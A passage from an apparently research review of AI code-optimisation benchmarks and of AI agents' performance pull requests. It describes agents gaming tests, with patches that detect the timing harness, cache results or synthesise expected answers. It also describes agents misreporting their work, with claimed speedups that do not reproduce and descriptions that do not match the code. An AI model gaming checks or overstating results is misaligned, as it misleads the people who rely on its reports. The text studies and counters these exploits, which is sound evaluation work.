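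Counting every one of these cases as reward hacking is too broad. If an operation takes 1% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 0.5% of the total, and timing noise can easily hide that. A genuine optimisation of a minor operation would often count as a hack under this rule. The 73.8% is therefore not comparable with HackDetector's 30%, but it does show how rarely a gain on an isolated operation led to a measurable benefit in model training.

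### Checks in the harness and stricter instructions

An automatic rule can catch some exploits more reliably than a judge. While developing SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues found patches that ran faster only when they detected that the harness was timing them. The harness now rejects any patch that adds code to find out which function called it. Ma and colleagues reason that an optimisation should never need this information. They confirmed that the rule rejects the exploits they had found and accepts the experts' patches. Only one of those patches uses such information, and it speeds up a pandas utility that makes error messages easier to trace.

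The reasoning doesn't hold for every library. In GSO's Pydantic task, the developer's own fix was a faster way to identify the caller, so SWE-fficiency's rule would presumably reject it. The rule does little harm in SWE-fficiency, which has no Pydantic tasks, but a benchmark with other libraries would need exceptions to it.

Fixed rules also catch only the exploits someone has thought of. SWE-fficiency's check did not detect the patches that cached results within a repetition, while GSO's judge did. PerfAgent used both because the judge can detect new exploits and the rule reliably catches known ones.

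The agent could also look for exploits in its own work. In the KernelBench study, Zhao and colleagues interrupted some agents and had them review their progress. Without reviews, 78.5% of the optimisations helped only in isolation. A review after each apparent improvement reduced this to 59.1%, and a 15% chance of a review after each step reduced it to 61.5%. But a 10% or 20% chance brought no reduction, and there is no obvious reason why only 15% would work, so some of the apparent benefit may be luck.

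Clarifying the instructions takes less work than any of these measures. In PERFOPT-Bench, Cui and colleagues noticed that a few agents had implausibly large speedups, including one of 492.8×. A performance expert examined the suspicious cases and identified seven shortcuts. The researchers then rewrote the task descriptions to state that the program must not depend on the benchmark's particular data or expected answers, and that the final evaluation might use different data. They discarded one result and reran the other six, which gave verified speedups of 1.0× to 13.1×.

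On a task to solve systems of equations, GPT-5.5 with the Codex agent software and Kimi K2.6 with OpenCode had both used the same shortcut, which Cui and colleagues call "answer synthesis". Under the stricter instructions, GPT-5.5 achieved a 13.1× speedup, the best verified result of any agent on that task, but Kimi K2.6 did not make the program faster.

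## What matching or beating the expert shows

When the GSO benchmark came out in May 2025, the best model matched the expert on fewer than 5% of tasks. About a year later, the best agent did so on more than 40%. On SWE-fficiency, agents now beat the expert on about half the tasks. The expert's patch was meant to be a difficult target, so these results raise the questions of what matching or beating it shows and how long it will remain useful as a target.

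### GSO scores since May 2025

The table shows the leading single-attempt score at five points in time. All five appear to be raw scores, with no exploits removed. The first two predate GSO's exploit detector.

| Date | Leading model | GSO score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude 4 | Under 5% |
| Summer 2025 | o3 | About 12% |
| Winter 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.5% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.2% |
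| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.1% |

At launch, Shetty and colleagues also reported that GPT-4o scored zero. In the summer update (GSO, 2025), o3 ranked first, with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 close behind. Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%, according to the winter update (GSO, 2025). Chen and colleagues recorded the score for Opus 4.6.

The newest figures come from a Stanford database of per-task results from the official reports by Shetty and colleagues. It lists GPT-5.5 at 40.2%, just behind Opus 4.7. Some of its other percentages are too high to compare with the leaderboard, apparently because it leaves out tasks with no recorded result. For example, GPT-5.2 has 32.2% in the database but 27.5% in Chen and colleagues' data. Both figures are consistent with 28 passes, out of 87 tasks in the database and all 102 in Chen and colleagues' data.

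Removing exploits would probably lower the recent scores a little. If Opus 4.7 exploited the tests as often as the 2025 models did, its adjusted score would be between 39% and 43%.

Opus 4.7 leads Opus 4.6 by only three tasks, which is a smaller difference than a model's settings can make. Of the database's two entries for Opus 4.6, the one marked "high", presumably for more reasoning, has 42 passes, and the other has at most 34.

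The larger rise since 2025 seems to reflect a change in how models approach the task. In the original tests, o4-mini made trivial changes in 30% of its attempts. When asked to speed up the blending of semi-transparent images in Pillow, it only added two compiler flags, although the project already used optimised builds. The expert had written special processor instructions by hand. According to GSO's winter update, the newer models explore more readily, try changes sooner, and are more likely to consider alternatives before choosing one.

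Recent results for SWE-fficiency are scarcer. Its public leaderboard lists February 2026 as its last update. In June, MiniMax reported a score of 0.348 for its M3 model, higher than any in Chen and colleagues' data, but the company ran the test under its own conditions. The harmonic mean is also a poor measure of progress because bad results on a few tasks can change it so much. The share of tasks on which an agent beat the expert is clearer. It was 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 46% for GPT-5, and 52% for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

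All these models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so the scores don't measure what the best agents can do at the end of 2026.

### Pooling ten agents

Chen and colleagues also examined ten public submissions for each of the 450 tasks whose reference patches had remained valid in every replay. At least one submission matched or beat the expert on 384 of these tasks, including 30 of the 39 from GSO and 354 of the 411 from SWE-fficiency.

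The best patches for the other 66 tasks usually came close to the expert's speedup. The median reached 85.3% of it on GSO and 87.9% on SWE-fficiency, so a typical patch would have needed to run 1.17 or 1.14 times as fast to match the expert. On nine SWE-fficiency tasks, however, no agent reached even half of the expert's speedup.

The pooled figure of 85% takes the best of ten results for each task, and a different agent may supply it each time, so it does not mean that AI agents match experts 85% of the time. No single submission in the data came near 85% on either benchmark. Ten agents that each had an independent 20% chance of solving any given task would together solve 89% of them.

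The real agents are individually stronger than that, but they tend to fail on the same tasks. The eight submissions on both leaderboards beat the expert on between 8% and 52% of SWE-fficiency's tasks. If their successes had been independent, these eight would have left about 1.5% of tasks unsolved, or six out of 411, but all ten together left 57. This comparison is rough because the individual rates cover all 498 tasks. Since the agents' failures overlap, an eleventh agent of the same kind would probably solve few of the remaining tasks.

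Timing noise also inflates the pool's results. If ten agents all submitted the expert's own patch, at least one copy would almost certainly record a slightly faster time than the reference. Some of the 384 matches may therefore be patches that are actually a percent or two slower than the expert's.

Chen and colleagues present the pooled count as an optimistic estimate of which tasks remain unsolved. It is useful for that purpose and relevant to systems that run several agents and keep the best patch. If the designers of such a system measured progress only by how many more tasks reached the expert's speed, they could show improvement on just 66 tasks.

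### Could the models have memorised the patches?

The experts' patches were on GitHub before the benchmarks existed, and models train on code from GitHub. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that material from SWE-bench Verified, which also uses public repositories, had leaked into training data. Its discussion of contamination covers GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which all have scores on GSO and SWE-fficiency.

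Shetty and colleagues argue that a patch which clearly outperforms the expert's is evidence against memorisation. This reasoning is sound, because an agent that reproduced the expert's patch from memory would only match its speed. But GSO's pass mark is 95% of the expert's performance, so a memorised patch would normally pass. The argument therefore applies only to patches that beat the expert's by more than timing noise, and GSO's score does not separate these from other passing patches.

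Even a patch much faster than the expert's could come from memory. A developer of a library such as numpy or pandas may have improved the same function again after the expert did. A model trained on the later version could reproduce it and beat the expert's patch. An agent could also recall the expert's patch and add one small improvement.

In December 2025, Shetty and colleagues published the logs and transcripts of agents' attempts at GSO. This helps research, and Chen and colleagues' audit depended on public results of this sort. However, a model trained since then may have read other agents' successful solutions, including any that beat the expert. The argument is considerably weaker for these models than it was in May 2025.

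The evidence suggests that older models weren't reciting the experts' patches much. They scored under 5% on GSO even though the answers were public. On SWE-fficiency, they often made no significant improvement in files where the expert had saved time, whereas reciting the expert's patch would have improved all of them. The same may not be true of later models.

A test less affected by memorisation would use optimisations that developers made after the model's training cutoff. SWE-fficiency has none for current models, because its newest pull requests are from March 2025. A benchmark could add new tasks every few months and report scores on them separately. If a model did much worse on the new tasks than on old ones of similar difficulty, memorisation would be a likely explanation.

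### Setting a target beyond parity

Once most agents match the expert on most tasks, a pass mark set at the expert's speed no longer tells them apart. GSO hasn't reached that point, but the pooled results suggest that few of its stable tasks are out of agents' reach. There are three obvious ways to keep such a benchmark useful as agents improve.

The easiest option is to raise p, the fraction of the expert's performance that a patch must reach. The GSO leaderboard describes values up to 1, but the formula allows higher ones. The customer script takes 3 seconds with the expert's patch, so an agent's patch would have to cut that to 2.4 seconds at p = 1.25 and 1.5 seconds at p = 2. Researchers could rescore old patches from their recorded runtimes without rerunning the agents.

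A fixed multiple of the expert's speed is easy to reach on some tasks and impossible on others. On the customer script, loading the file takes 2 seconds and the expert left that step alone, so an agent can reach 1.5 seconds only by improving the loader too. If the expert had already made both steps nearly as fast as they can be, no agent could pass at p = 2, and graders would learn nothing from the task. A higher p therefore favours agents on tasks where the expert did a mediocre job.

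Raising p may also change how much exploits matter. Shetty and Jain found that exploits became rarer as they tightened the threshold, but that trend may not continue far above parity. Returning a stored answer can be hundreds of times faster than computing it, so exploits could make up an unusually large share of the patches that pass a very high threshold.

The second option is to replace the expert's patch with the fastest correct patch so far. If an agent has brought the customer script down to 2.4 seconds, that becomes the target. Unlike a higher p, this requires only a speed that somebody has already reached on that task. If no agent has beaten the expert on a task, the expert's patch remains the target.

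Before adopting a faster patch as the new reference, researchers should time it again on several machines, because the fastest of ten timings is likely to be a lucky one. They also have to be sure that the patch is not an exploit. At present an undetected exploit gives one agent one undeserved pass, but if it became the reference, it could make the task impossible for every honest agent that follows.

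New references would also make scores incomparable with earlier ones, since an agent could improve while its score fell. Publishing two scores would solve this. A score against the original human patches would show progress since 2025, and a score against the fastest verified patches would separate the leading agents.

The third option is to rely on the speedup ratio, which Ma and colleagues chose partly because it leaves room above parity.

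In practice, the harmonic mean gives little credit for beating the expert by a wide margin. Consider an agent that matches the expert on 448 tasks and is ten times faster on the other 50, each of which then adds 0.1 to the sum in the formula. It would score

498 ÷ (448 + 5) = 1.10

If it were a thousand times faster on those 50 tasks, it would score 1.11. An agent can raise its score by being somewhat better on every task, but a breakthrough on only a tenth of them adds little.

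The effect is even stronger for today's agents, because their worst tasks dominate the sum. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.225 and beat the expert on 212 tasks. If its patches for those tasks had cut the programs' running time to zero, its score would have risen to 0.249 at most.

Faster references seem the best of the three for comparing strong agents, as long as the old score remains available. Raising p is a reasonable stopgap up to perhaps 1.1 or 1.2, where most tasks are probably still possible. None of the three helps show whether maintainers would want the faster program.

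### How maintainers respond to agents' optimisations

GSO and SWE-fficiency measure the speed of an agent's patch, but not whether the project's maintainers would accept it. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the opposite situation, in which maintainers decide whether to accept a patch, usually without anyone measuring its speed.

The researchers started with AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that AI agents opened on GitHub, and took 71,677 of them from repositories with more than 100 stars. A text filter picked out 7,660 that seemed to be about performance. Language models and then three of the researchers screened these, keeping 1,262 whose main change was meant to remove an inefficiency. These pull requests came from six agents, including Devin, GitHub's Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, and were opened no later than October 2025.

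Maintainers had closed 1,105 of the 1,262 pull requests and merged 57% of those. They gave no reason for 61% of the rejections and asked for a measurement in only 3% of them. Half of the merges came within about 75 minutes of the pull request.

These decisions are a limited measure of quality. The people who run Codex usually open its pull requests, and in 81% of the merged cases the same person also accepted the change. The strongest predictor of acceptance was the repository's past merge rate for agent pull requests. Maintainers accepted 33% of the performance fixes in repositories where they had merged at most 40% of earlier agent pull requests, and 84% where they had merged more than 90%.

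A case from crewAI, a library for building agents, shows that whether a change is merged can have little to do with the code itself. Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated text in the model's prompt. Nobody approved the change, and after eight days Devin closed the request for inactivity. Four weeks later a human developer proposed the same deletion and merged it 14 minutes later.

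Still, deleted lines made up a larger share of the changed lines in merged fixes (26%) than in rejected ones (15%). The pattern held for each of the three largest agents and within repositories. Qi and colleagues interpret this as a preference for fixes that replace existing code over fixes that add new components. In the Git client GitButler, for example, Copilot found that the program looked up the user's name and email separately for every branch, and it wrote a new caching service with 14 methods. A maintainer closed the request within 90 minutes because the project already had a system that could cache the result.

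To test whether this difference is visible in the code, they gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each with one merged and one rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository, and hid the outcomes. The model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, often because the other one added more machinery or was harder to read. Its training data may have included some of the outcomes, so this result is only suggestive. If it holds, a benchmark could use a similar comparison to report maintainability as well as speed.

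### Rerunning the claimed speedups

Qi and colleagues then tested whether the speedups were real. They sampled 30 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement, and could run 23 of them. An AI agent built the software before and after each change and ran the same workload three times on each version. A claim counted as reproduced if the measured improvement was at least half of the claimed one. A fix with a claimed 3× speedup, for example, had to reach at least 2×.

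They tested 30 merged fixes more thoroughly, using three workload sizes and running each version 12 times at each size. In these tests, a fix had to make the program at least 5% faster on the largest workload, by a statistically reliable margin, and the result had to be consistent with any figure the agent had claimed.

| | Rejected fixes | Merged fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Number run | 23 | 30 |
| Improvement confirmed | 6 | 18 |
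| Some improvement, but less than required | 4 | 3 |
| Not confirmed | 13 | 9 |

Six of the 13 failures among the rejected fixes made the program slower. One change was meant to save work by applying a database query's row limit at a different point, but it made a query on 1,000 rows 80 times slower. In another case, the code didn't contain the change given in the description.

The table doesn't prove that maintainers can tell good optimisations from bad ones, because its two columns aren't comparable. The researchers chose the merged and rejected fixes differently, timed them differently and applied different rules to them. Most merged fixes made no numerical claim, so they only had to be 5% faster. For 16 of the rejected fixes, the AI agent had to invent the workload, and a poorly chosen workload could hide a real gain. Qi and colleagues draw no conclusion from the difference between the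 columns.

Taken on their own, the results for the merged fixes are more troubling. Nine of the 30 gave no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions didn't mention, and in ten of these the new version failed or gave a different result on inputs the function was supposed to handle. One fix to a rate limiter, which restricts how often each client can use a service, let a blocked client back in once more than 1,024 clients were active.

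The tests that came with the fixes would rarely have revealed any of this. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they passed on it too, so they couldn't show that the fix had improved anything. The sample is small and weighted towards simple, self-contained changes, whose gains disappear easily, so the true failure rate could be lower.

This partly supports timing every benchmark patch against both the base program and the expert's version. It also weakens the idea that a merge validates an optimisation, at least when an agent wrote it. For SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues timed each expert patch before including it, so the benchmark does not rely on the merge alone. But its correctness tests could miss behaviour changes like those Qi and colleagues found. They generated new tests for the lines each fix had changed, whereas SWE-fficiency selects existing tests by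 the lines the expert changed.

### Other workloads, memory and finding the bottleneck

The verdict on a fix can also depend heavily on the workload. Eight of the 30 merged fixes were slower than the original code at one of the three sizes. One fix to a Java library replaced a step-by-step search through a list of keys with a binary search. It was 4.8 times faster with 600 keys and 9% slower with four. A benchmark that timed only the larger case would record a clear success, even though most users of that function might have only a handful of keys.

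Runtime alone also doesn't measure memory use. One of the merged fixes, to a WhatsApp library, had a reported speedup of 1.25× but allocated about 10% more memory than before. Chen and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks measure memory and latency (the time a user waits for one response) as well as processor time, since improving one can make another worse. Sarıkayak and colleagues already grade memory in SWE-Opt.

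The largest omission may be the work of finding what to optimise. In all three main benchmarks, somebody has already found an operation worth speeding up. Chen and colleagues would like benchmarks to include this search. An agent would start from profiles or traces and choose among several plausible targets, with workloads it cannot fully see while writing the patch.

In one rejected fix, to a graphics extension for the game Skyrim, Copilot stored the results of frequent lookups so that the program wouldn't repeat them. When a reviewer asked what this would save in practice, Copilot replied that the gains were much smaller than it had first described. The reviewer then asked the repository's owner, "did you have any evidence this was a hot path?", meaning code that runs often enough to affect overall speed. The request was closed four hours after it opened.

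In the other case, Copilot made a monitoring tool load its heaviest components only when it received its first command. Copilot measured a drop in the module's load time from about 170 milliseconds to 13. The maintainer pointed out that every session begins with that command, so the tool would still load the same components each time, only slightly later. A benchmark that timed module loading would have recorded a speedup of about 13×.
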